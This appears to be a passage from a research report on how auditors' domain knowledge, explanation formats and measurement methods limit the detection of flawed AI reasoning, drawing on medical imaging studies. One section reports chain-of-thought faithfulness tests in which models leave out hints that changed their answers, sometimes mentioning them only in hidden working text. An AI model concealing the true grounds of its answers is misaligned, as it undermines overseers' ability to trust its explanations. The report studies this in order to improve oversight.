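# How an Auditor's Domain Knowledge Limits Which Faulty Model Reasoning Can Be Caught

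## How an auditor checks a model through its explanation

Many AI models explain their answers. A model that reads X-rays may highlight the area of lung that drove its diagnosis, and a chatbot will usually write out its reasons. The person deciding whether to rely on the answer often has little else to judge it by. In this report, an auditor is anyone who reads a model's output and explanation to judge whether they are sound, whatever their job title. An auditor who knows the subject should catch more faults than one who does not, but how many more has to be measured, and it depends on a good deal besides knowledge.

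Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) give a typical case in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*. They gave GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that could read images, 207 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s image quiz. They prompted it to describe the image, recall the relevant medical knowledge and then reason to an answer. One question showed two skin lesions from different angles. GPT-4V chose malignant syphilis, a rare and severe form of the infection, and cited several pieces of evidence. The diagnosis was right, but the model had failed to recognize that both lesions came from the same disease.

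A doctor who sees this output in a clinic has no confirmed diagnosis to check it against. The doctor can accept the model's diagnosis, reject it, or accept it while distrusting the account of the photographs. The choice matters for other patients too, because a model that misreads one pair of lesions and still gives the right diagnosis may misread another pair and give the wrong one.

### Kinds of explanation

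Here, an explanation is whatever the auditor is given as the grounds for the model's answer. A heatmap, or saliency map, is a coloured overlay marking the parts of an image that most influenced the model. Some systems show similar cases instead. In the user study *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022), people judged an image classifier's right and wrong answers with examples as the explanation. A written rationale states reasons in sentences. A chain of thought is the step-by-step text a language model writes on the way to its answer, such as GPT-4V's response to the syphilis question.

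The form of an explanation limits what an auditor can learn from it. A heatmap over the lower right lung shows a radiologist where the model found its evidence, but not what the model took that evidence to be. A sentence can name the finding, but it may have little to do with the computation that produced the answer. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) produced both forms of explanation for the same chest X-ray model. They derived the heatmaps from the network that made the diagnosis. The written rationales came from a text generator trained on radiology reports. This generator received the predicted diagnosis as an input, so it wrote reasons for an answer that already existed.

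An explanation can be correct, faithful or plausible, and these qualities are easy to confuse. For example, a model might report pneumonia because of a marker that one hospital prints in the corner of its films. Researchers call this marker a shortcut because it predicted pneumonia in the training data but has nothing to do with lungs. The explanation under the image, however, mentions an opacity in the lower right lung. If the opacity is there, the explanation is correct, because its statement about the case is true. It is not faithful, because it does not give the reason for the model's answer. It is plausible, because a radiologist will probably find it convincing.

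*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a standard source for the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations, warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it. Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions of these tests can vary across tasks and models.

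Papers also use the term "explanation correctness" in different senses. Kayser and colleagues use it to mean clinical truth, which three radiologists rated on a seven-point scale. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean faithfulness. The difference matters for any claim about domain knowledge. A radiologist can check the film to see whether the opacity exists, but even with more years of radiology training could not tell from the film whether the model used it.

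### Wrong answers and flawed reasoning

Reasoning is flawed when its grounds are false or do not support the answer, whether or not the answer is right. A wrong answer and flawed reasoning can therefore occur separately, as the table shows. The syphilis case fills one cell. Another example comes from *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025), in which models answered radiology questions with access to reference reports. Some linked nosebleeds to an arteriovenous malformation, an abnormal connection between an artery and a vein, although the report they were given described a widened lung vein with no such connection. The two examples in the left-hand column are invented.

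| | Grounds true and supporting the answer | Grounds false or not supporting the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | The model reports a broken wrist and points to the fracture line | The model names malignant syphilis but misreads how the two lesions are related |
| **Answer wrong** | Fever, cough and a shadow on the film support pneumonia, but the shadow is a tumour | The model diagnoses an arteriovenous malformation that the report rules out |

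Jin and colleagues had physicians review GPT-4V's reasoning, and the physicians found flaws in 35.5% of the rationales behind correct answers. Most of these flaws were errors in reading the image (27.2% of correct answers), with fewer in the reasoning steps (12.4%) and in medical knowledge (8.9%). GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, so about 60 correct answers had flawed rationales, compared with 38 wrong answers. An auditor who looked only for wrong answers would have missed all of these flawed rationales.

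These figures describe a model from 2023 and early 2024, and they depend on who was judging, since only one physician reviewed each question. When additional physicians judged the 34 internal medicine questions, agreement on the image descriptions was moderate, with a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Most experiments measure only whether people catch wrong answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice. The common measures, such as the accuracy of final decisions (16 studies) and the acceptance of incorrect advice (13 studies), all assess the answer. Baer and colleagues found just three earlier experiments that directly varied whether explanations were right or wrong, and all three measured how accurate the person and the AI were together. By such a measure, an auditor who accepts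 a correct diagnosis on false grounds counts as fully correct. The experiments therefore provide much evidence about how people handle wrong answers (the bottom row of the table) but rather little about whether they notice faulty reasoning behind a correct answer (the upper right cell).

### Four conditions for catching a fault

To catch a flaw, an auditor needs four things to go right. The fault has to show in the explanation. The auditor has to know something that contradicts it. The auditor has to apply that knowledge to the case at hand. Finally, the auditor has to act on the conflict, by rejecting the answer, correcting it or passing it to someone else. Since each condition matters only when the ones before it hold, the chance of a catch is a product of conditional probabilities:

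P(catch) = P(shows) × P(knows | shows) × P(applies | shows, knows) × P(acts | shows, knows, applies)

The product above is a bookkeeping device, not a model from the literature, though similar frameworks exist. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) require that an overseer have the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) come closer to the product in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, asking whether overseers have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly, and then whether they can intervene and have a workable intervention available. Both frameworks describe what a person in an oversight role needs. The product concerns a single fault in a single explanation, so we can ask what happens when only the auditor's knowledge changes.

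*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) illustrates all four conditions in one task. Twenty professionals, including designers, product managers and data scientists, had 30 minutes to build a model with an AI coding agent that would predict which employees would leave a company. The data did not record who had left, as stated in the task brief. In the researchers' own trials, the agent by default invented a substitute for the missing record from certain variables, then "predicted" it from those same variables. The resulting accuracy of 0.90 or more was meaningless. Of the 15 participants whose notebooks presented a trained model, 11 made this error.

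The fault was visible in the code that built the stand-in, but not in the accuracy figure that a hurried reader looks at. To recognise it, a participant had to know why predicting a quantity from its own components proves nothing. That knowledge helped only those who asked how the agent had built the stand-in. Acting on the answer then meant taking apart a notebook that looked finished, in limited time. The experts in the study examined the agent's work this way more often, and they completed less of the task.

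Jin and colleagues offer some direct evidence on the knowledge condition. They recruited one physician for each of nine specialties, and the physicians who answered more quiz questions correctly also found flaws in a larger share of the model's rationales. The rank correlation was 0.917, which is strikingly high but based on only nine people. Each physician also judged different questions, so a specialty in which the model did badly or the judge was strict could push the figure in either direction. The physicians also had the official explanations beside them as they judged. Auditors don't need to know everything from memory, however. In the same study, the physicians' own accuracy rose from 77.8% to 95.2% when they could use reference material and search the internet.

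An auditor can know a fact and still fail to apply it. According to *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), people detect model errors by comparing what the explanation reveals about the model with their own correct sense of which features are relevant to the task and how each relates to the outcome. People often skip this comparison. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite evidence against it, can stop an auditor from looking for a conflict or from trusting one once found. Even an auditor who trusts the conflict may not act on it, and Gaube and colleagues list authority, willingness, effort and cost among the obstacles.

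In an invented example, 60% of faults show in the explanation, and the auditor knows something that contradicts 80% of those, applies that knowledge 70% of the time, and acts on the conflict 70% of the time. The auditor then catches about 24% of all faults (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7). With perfect knowledge and the other rates unchanged, the auditor would catch about 29%. A reader from outside the field, whose knowledge contradicts only 20% of the visible faults, would catch about 6%.

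In this example, an auditor's knowledge limits which faults can be caught more than it guarantees catching them. An auditor with no knowledge catches almost nothing, but one who knows everything still misses seven faults in ten, because the other three conditions cap the share caught at 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 29%. Better explanations would help the knowledgeable auditor more than further study would. If 90% of faults showed in the explanation instead of 60%, the original auditor would catch 35% of all faults.

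In practice, a change in an auditor's knowledge usually changes the other terms in the formula too. An expert may apply knowledge more fluently than a beginner and feel freer to object, so the gap between them could be wider than the change in the knowledge term alone suggests. An auditor can also reject a flawed answer without noticing the flaw, because they distrust AI in general or make a lucky guess. Such a rejection isn't a catch under the formula, but an experiment that only counts rejections will record it as one.

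### How experiments measure it

The simplest measure is accuracy under wrong advice, which is how often the auditor ends with the right answer when the model is wrong. Accuracy over all cases is less informative. Kayser and colleagues set their model to be right 70% of the time, so a participant who agreed with everything would have scored about 70% without reading any films. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, makes the AI's score alone the starting point for every test question.

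Other studies count adherence, which means ending with the model's answer, and override, which means ending with a different one. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two measures of adherence. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the model's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the model's answer. The switch fraction is a better measure of influence, since two competent readers will agree on most cases without either persuading the other. It requires participants to commit to an answer before they see the advice, and 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used such a procedure. Neither fraction distinguishes good advice from bad, so a switch to an incorrect diagnosis counts the same as a switch to a correct one.

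Researchers also ask auditors to rate the quality or usefulness of the advice. These ratings are easy to collect and can reveal doubts that never led to an override, but they are weak evidence of detection. In the study by Kayser and colleagues, participants judged the model with heatmaps to be on average 17% less accurate than the model with written rationales, although both had the same accuracy by design.

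Unlike these measures, signal detection theory distinguishes between an auditor who can tell good reasoning from bad and one who simply objects a lot. Psychologists developed it for observers picking a faint signal out of noise, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed it for the detection of AI errors. The theory assumes that each explanation leaves the auditor with some amount of suspicion, and that the auditor objects whenever suspicion passes a threshold. It also assumes that flawed explanations arouse more suspicion on average, though some sound ones arouse more than some flawed ones. An objection to flawed reasoning is called a hit, and an objection to sound reasoning is called a false alarm.

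Two numbers then describe the auditor. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion that flawed and sound explanations arouse, in units of their spread. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual estimates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

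The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.7) is 0.52 and z(0.1) is −1.28. A d′ of zero means the auditor cannot tell flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. A positive c means the auditor objects only when strongly suspicious.

In a hypothetical audit of 100 explanations, 20 are flawed. Auditors A and B each flag 14 of the flawed ones. A also flags 8 of the 80 sound ones, and B flags 40.

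| | Flawed ones flagged (of 20) | Sound ones flagged (of 80) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor A | 14 | 8 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Auditor B | 14 | 40 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.52 | −0.26 |
| Auditor A with a lower threshold | 18 | 24 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.81 | −0.38 |

A is far more useful than B, although an experiment that showed people only flawed explanations would find them equally good. The reasoning is flawed in 14 of the 22 cases where A objects, compared with 14 of 54 for B, so colleagues would soon learn to ignore B. In the bottom row, A has become more suspicious without learning anything. A catches four more flaws but raises sixteen more false alarms, and d′ doesn't change. A warning that the model makes mistakes could produce this change, and a researcher who counted only the catches would report it as an improvement in skill.

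The best threshold depends on the stakes and on how common flaws are. If one explanation in five is flawed and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, auditor A would do best with c at about 0.77, which means objecting less often than A does now. If missing a flaw is four times as bad as objecting needlessly, the best value of c is zero. Subject knowledge should show up mainly in d′, while willingness to object shows up mainly in c.

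Small experiments give imprecise estimates of both d′ and c. If A had flagged 12 flawed explanations instead of 14, d′ would have been 1.53, and if A had flagged 16, it would have been 2.12. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 makes z infinite, so researchers usually add half a case to each count and one case to each total. Papers also differ in what they count as the signal. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats correct advice as the signal and acceptance as the response, so a person who rarely objects has a negative c there and a positive c in the table above. d′ is the same under either convention.

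The floor effect also complicates comparisons between strong and weak readers, because a person whose score is already near the bottom cannot fall much further. Suppose a specialist gets 80% of cases right alone and a student gets 20%, and both follow wrong advice half the time and otherwise keep their own answer. On cases with wrong advice, the specialist's accuracy drops 40 points to 40%, and the student's drops 10 points to 10%. The student looks four times as resistant to bad advice, although both followed it equally often. Even a student who followed wrong advice nine times in ten would lose just 18 points.

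One remedy is to count only the cases where a person started with the right answer and then received wrong advice, and to measure how often the person kept the right answer. Raees and Papangelis call this measure relative self-reliance. It removes the bias but leaves less data. Out of 20 cases with wrong advice, about 16 would count for the specialist and about 4 for the student.

A floor effect may also have shaped the results of Baer and colleagues. Their 200 participants tried to predict which of two classes a simulated AI would choose, using heatmaps that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% faithful. Accuracy was lower at 70% than at 100%, but no lower at 55% than at 70%. The researchers consider this consistent with a threshold beyond which more errors in the heatmaps don't reduce accuracy further. But even with fully faithful heatmaps, only some participants did well above chance, and the accuracy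 of those already guessing could not fall much further.

### What counts as expertise

In studies that compare "experts" with "novices", expertise can refer to at least three things: training in the subject, years of experience, and knowledge of AI. Training can be more or less relevant to the task. A task expert is trained for the task under review, such as a radiologist reading a chest X-ray. An emergency physician has a medical degree and reads X-rays at work but is not a task expert. The 85 participants in the study by Kayser and colleagues were also between novices and task experts. They were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but had not specialised in radiology.

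People with more training usually also have more experience. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) gave 50 difficult images to four board-certified radiologists and four radiology trainees. Without AI help, the radiologists scored 83% and the trainees 45%. The radiologists had more training and had also seen more patients, so the gap cannot be attributed to either alone. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by type of scan puts the trainees between 53% and 58%, which cannot average to 45%.

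*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) divides knowledge more finely, into formal knowledge, instrumental knowledge of how to apply it, and personal knowledge. It also separates a person's knowledge of machine learning from their knowledge of the subject. In terms of the four conditions, formal knowledge should mostly determine whether an auditor knows the contradicting fact, and instrumental knowledge whether the auditor applies it. If so, a recent graduate and a veteran could know the same facts and still catch different numbers of faults.

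An auditor who knows enough about AI to realize that a text generator may have written the rationale after the fact can doubt a convincing paragraph without knowing any radiology. That doubt may lead to more objections without making them more accurate. The survey *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) found that many studies sort people into domain experts and lay users, and argued that AI literacy deserves attention too, since it affects how people interpret what the system shows them. Attitudes toward AI also need to be considered separately. Ma and colleagues measured trust in AI apart from expertise and found that participants with more trust felt more confident and satisfied, but their work was rated no higher.

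Of the 22 studies on reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople or crowd workers, and many gave them tasks unrelated to what they knew. Researchers can still learn about subject knowledge from such participants by varying the material instead of the people. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* did this by comparing judgments of a classifier reading familiar Western digits with judgments of one reading digits in Kannada, a script from southern India. A difference between the two conditions is hard to attribute to years of professional experience or to knowledge of AI.

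## Faults the explanation hides and wrong reasons behind right answers

A radiologist who knows everything about pneumonia can still miss a fault that the explanation omits. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a real precedent for the earlier example of the hospital marker. A network detected pneumonia on chest X-rays by using markers specific to each hospital, which worked because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. To catch such a shortcut, an auditor has to find out what the network used, which for images is usually done with a heatmap.

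### How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the best-known methods. It works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through many layers. Each layer produces a stack of grids called feature maps, each with high values wherever the network detects one pattern, such as a hazy texture or a straight edge. In the last convolutional layers of VGG, a network common at the time, each grid has only 14 × 14 cells.

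To explain a diagnosis of pneumonia, Grad-CAM starts from the network's score for pneumonia, y. It computes how much y would rise if the value in each cell of each feature map rose slightly. The average of these slopes over all the cells of map k is that map's weight:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y / ∂A_k(i, j)

Here A_k(i, j) is the value of map k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells. The method then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together cell by cell, and sets any negative total to zero:

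heat(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j))

Software stretches the resulting grid to the size of the image and colours it.

The adding-up step discards the information an auditor most needs, which is what feature the network used. Suppose one cell of a chest film contains both a hazy patch and a drainage tube. Two networks each have one feature map for haze and another for tubes, and both maps have the value 3 in that cell and 0 elsewhere. The first network gives haze a weight of 2 and tubes a weight of 0, so the cell's heat is 2 × 3 + 0 × 3 = 6. The second gives haze 0 and tubes 2, so the heat is again 6. The two heatmaps are identical, but only the first network is using a sign of disease. A radiologist who sees colour over the haze will probably assume that the network used the haze. This mistake is realistic, since *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) lists chest tubes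 among the features that medical models have relied on in place of disease.

Grad-CAM loses information in other ways too. Setting negative totals to zero removes the evidence against a diagnosis, so a region that made pneumonia less likely looks the same as one that made no difference. The grid is also coarse, with each cell covering about 3 centimetres on a chest film 43 centimetres tall. Selvaraju and colleagues noted this problem in their heatmap for "tiger cat", which picked out the cat in a photograph but left unclear why the network had chosen that kind of cat. They multiplied the heatmap by a second, finer visualization, which brought out the stripes. On an X-ray, a finer map would separate haze from a tube only where the two occupy different pixels.

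### Whether heatmaps reveal a shortcut nobody suspects

Heatmaps have exposed networks that rely on shortcuts. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) compared two networks that classified skin lesions equally well, and the heatmaps for one highlighted the dark corners of the photographs, where there is no lesion. The paper concluded that a clinician could treat a heatmap centred on a clearly irrelevant region as a warning to ignore the prediction, but that a heatmap centred on the lesion does not justify trust in the network.

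That warning helps only if the auditor notices the region and recognises it as irrelevant. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class as a shortcut. They kept a network as a defective example only if adding the shortcut to an image of another class switched its answer more than 85% of the time.

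The heatmaps marked the tag when a network relied on it. On the hand X-rays, their similarity (1 means identical) to an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 across four methods. But the heatmaps of a normal network, which did not use the tag, also resembled the ideal one, with scores from 0.46 to 0.61. On the dog photographs, the normal network's range fell within the defective network's (0.73 to 0.81, compared with 0.71 to 0.88). All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

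Two hundred people then judged dog-breed classifiers with one of three kinds of explanation or none. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some received a warning about possible shortcuts. Each rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Defective model, warning |
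|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the group that saw concept scores clearly rejected the defective model, and only when warned. These scores measure how strongly a network's answer depends on a concept, such as "floppy ears" or "text tag", which the auditor defines with example images. An auditor who never thinks of tags gets no score for tags, and Adebayo and colleagues found that the scores for other concepts did not reveal that the model depended on tags.

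Even the one success is ambiguous. The warning lowered that group's median rating of the defective model from 3 to 2, but it also lowered the median rating of the normal model from 4 to 3, so the gap stayed at one point. In signal detection terms, the warning may have made these participants more suspicious without making them better at telling the two models apart, though medians on a five-point scale are too crude to settle this.

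Participants had no reason to suspect the text tag, although it takes no professional training to see that a tag is irrelevant to a dog's breed. With medical images, having a reason for suspicion often depends on knowing how a hospital collected its data. For example, Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner. A technician who knows which scanner the emergency department uses might think of this before a radiologist who is far better at spotting fractures.

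*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) soon took a more hopeful view, arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. It proposed a common scale for comparing methods in such cases. However, such a score measures what the explanations contain, which people may not be able to see.

More recent evidence is worse for heatmaps. In a well-known success, a heatmap highlighted a photographer's watermark that a classifier was partly using to recognize horses. Clark and colleagues asked whether the heatmap would have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had not relied on it. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 9,600 photographs. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful shortcut. In another it appeared on half of each, so it was useless, and in a third it did not appear.

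The networks trained on the first version did learn the shortcut. Their performance, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the animal. But all five heatmap methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance whenever an image had a watermark, whichever version the network had trained on. Whether the image had a watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the watermark had been a useful shortcut or noise in training accounted for 2% or 3%. The heatmaps looked much like the output of a simple edge filter, which doesn't use a network.

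An auditor who objected whenever the heatmap highlighted the watermark would therefore catch the networks that used it but wrongly flag most of those that did not. The study did not include Grad-CAM, and pet photographs with bright watermarks differ greatly from X-rays. Still, it weakens the earlier reports of success, because a heatmap that marks any conspicuous object will sometimes mark a shortcut by chance.

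Developers can also train a model so that its heatmaps look right. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and added a coloured square, a matching type of background or a colour cast as a shortcut for predicting the kind of garment. They then penalized networks for heatmaps that highlighted areas outside the garment. Agreement between the heatmaps and the garments rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer worked rose by at most 1.6 points. Training the networks on images of the garment alone raised accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points.

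An auditor would find less to object to in the improved heatmaps, although the networks had hardly changed. The colour cast is the hardest case because it covers the garment as well as the background, so a network that uses only the cast could still produce a heatmap centred perfectly on the garment.

### What a chain of thought leaves out

A chain of thought can describe what the model used, so in principle it avoids the main weakness of a heatmap. In practice, this depends on whether the chain of thought is faithful. To test faithfulness, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

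In 2025, a test of this kind found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. Another language model judged the 10,276 cases in which a written hint had changed the answer, and found that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 70% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size had little effect on it. In about one in ten of all runs with a written hint, the hint changed the answer and the chain of thought did not acknowledge it.

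Models acknowledged 79% of the hints that came from supposed unauthorized access to the answer key, but only 54% of those from a professor and 36% of those that cited the model's own earlier answer. Auditors are more likely to have told a model their own opinion than to have leaked it an answer key, so the hints they give are more likely to be of a kind that models acknowledged less often.

Which text the auditor reads also matters. Reasoning models write a long working text before the answer that users see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) classified 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% the working text mentioned the hint but the final answer did not, and in 11.8% neither did. Someone reading only the final answer would have found the hint in about a third of cases, while someone reading both texts would have found it in 88%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an extreme case,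 Young found a mention in 93% of working texts and in none of the final answers. Many commercial models now show only a summary of the working text, so their users may be closer to someone who reads only the answer.

These percentages depend partly on how faithfulness is measured. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly double the earlier 39%, and suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a more generous judge could explain the difference. For hints from a professor, the language-model judge counted 54% of cases as acknowledged, while a procedure that began with a keyword search counted 97%. Much of the gap comes from cases where the text mentions the professor without clearly relying on their opinion. The companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), therefore argues that a single faithfulness figure for a model is misleading.

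Researchers also disagree about what it shows when a chain of thought doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) found that many of the chains rejected by the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half of them in some models. Letting models write more raised the rate at which they mentioned the hint to as much as 90% in some settings, which suggests that they had left out some hints only to be brief. The paper also found that a hint can change the steps in the chain of thought that lead to the answer without being mentioned there. Some of the models tested had only three to eight billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the largest ones.

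*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models state such influences significantly more often than non-reasoning models. However, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even in answers to ordinary questions with no planted hint.

Subject knowledge can help an auditor find the errors a hidden influence causes in a model's argument, but it can't reveal the influence itself. Suppose a model picks a wrong option in a chemistry question because a professor favors it, then writes a chemical argument for that option. Because the conclusion is false, the argument must contain a false premise or a bad step, and a chemist may find it without ever learning about the professor. If the professor is right, the argument can be flawless. The chemist then has nothing to object to, even though the same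 model would have defended a wrong answer just as readily.

### Biased models and hospital clinicians

A reader can also miss a shortcut when the explanation shows visible signs of it. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a randomized study in the medical journal *JAMA* that deliberately created this situation. The participants were 457 hospitalist physicians (who treat patients admitted to hospital), nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

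The clinicians worked through two cases alone and six with a model's predictions. Three of the six used a standard model, and the other three used a model to which the researchers had given a systematic bias. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either the predictions alone (231 people) or the predictions with heatmaps (226 people).

On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points they gained or lost with each model, and the 95% confidence intervals.

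| | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. That interval includes both zero and a useful benefit, since 7.2 points would be more than half the loss. The gap between the rows is a better test of whether heatmaps helped clinicians tell the models apart. Clinicians did 14.2 points better with the standard model than with the biased one when they saw only predictions, and 13.5 points better when they also saw heatmaps. If the heatmaps had exposed the bias, the second gap should have been much smaller.

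Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Any hospital clinician knows that low bone density isn't a sign of pneumonia, so a lack of medical knowledge probably doesn't explain the result, and one of the other three conditions must have failed.

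The heatmap may not have shown the fault clearly enough. A heatmap can colour a bone, but it cannot show that the model is using bone density to estimate age. Ribs also lie in front of the lungs on a chest film, so a clinician could mistake colour over a rib for colour over lung tissue. To find the fault, the clinician had to work out that the model was responding to bone, that thin bone indicates age, and that age was driving the prediction. That takes medical knowledge and some knowledge of how image models go wrong. Jabbour seems to favour this reading, telling Malcom and Smith that the clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating".

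Clinicians may also have understood the heatmap but failed to apply what they knew. They were diagnosing a patient from symptoms and laboratory results, and nobody had asked them to look for faults in the model. Or they may have noticed the odd colouring and followed the prediction anyway, perhaps because they assumed the model had detected something they could not. Accuracy figures alone cannot distinguish these possibilities. A follow-up could easily do so by asking clinicians what the heatmap marks, whether that feature bears on the diagnosis, and only then what they would decide. The first question tests whether clinicians can see the fault in the heatmap, the second whether they apply the relevant knowledge, and the third whether they act on it.

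### Experts who did find shortcuts

Experts have found faults of this kind under other circumstances. In 2023, DeGrave and colleagues published an audit of five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. They used a generative model to alter each image until the classifier's output changed, while keeping the rest of the image as similar as possible. Dermatologists then compared the versions and described the differences. Some were in features that dermatologists use, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion. Others were in the texture of the surrounding skin or the colour balance of the photograph, which should not determine the diagnosis.

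With this form of explanation, if the lesion stays the same and the whole photograph turns pinker, the dermatologist can see that colour matters, whereas a heatmap would have coloured the same region in either case. The classifier's answer also changes, which shows that the alteration affected it. But when the generative model alters several features at once, the dermatologist can't tell which of them mattered. The audit did not compare dermatologists with less expert readers, so it is unclear how much the result depended on their training. A layperson might well notice a change of colour, but would have trouble judging whether a change in pigment pattern was medically reasonable.

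In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a 1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that low-risk patients could be treated at home and the others admitted. One of the models learned a written rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors recognised at once that the rule was dangerous because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more serious. The pattern was real because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that fewer of them died.

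The model's predictions about asthma matched what had happened to the patients in the records, so an auditor using the usual test of comparing predictions with outcomes would have found no error. The reasoning failed only as a basis for deciding who needed hospital care, because a patient sent home under the rule would not receive the intensive care that made the rule true. An auditor would need medical knowledge to spot this problem, and would need to know how the hospitals had treated the patients in the data to explain it.

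The project also had a neural network that predicted deaths more accurately than the models people could read, but the researchers decided against using it on patients. It had learned from the same records and had probably picked up the same pattern about asthma, but they were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. The doctors could use their knowledge of asthma to catch the error only in the model that displayed its rules.

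These experts had a different job from the clinicians in Jabbour's study, so we can't conclude that they simply knew more. They were examining a model and could look at general rules or at many altered images, while Jabbour's clinicians saw one patient and one heatmap at a time. Most of those clinicians would surely have objected to a sentence stating that asthma protects against pneumonia.

### Right doses with shuffled reasons

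In all these cases, except perhaps the skin audit, the flawed reasoning came with a flawed answer or bad consequences for someone. To isolate the reasoning, an experiment has to keep the answer fixed and change only the reasons for it. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few such tests.

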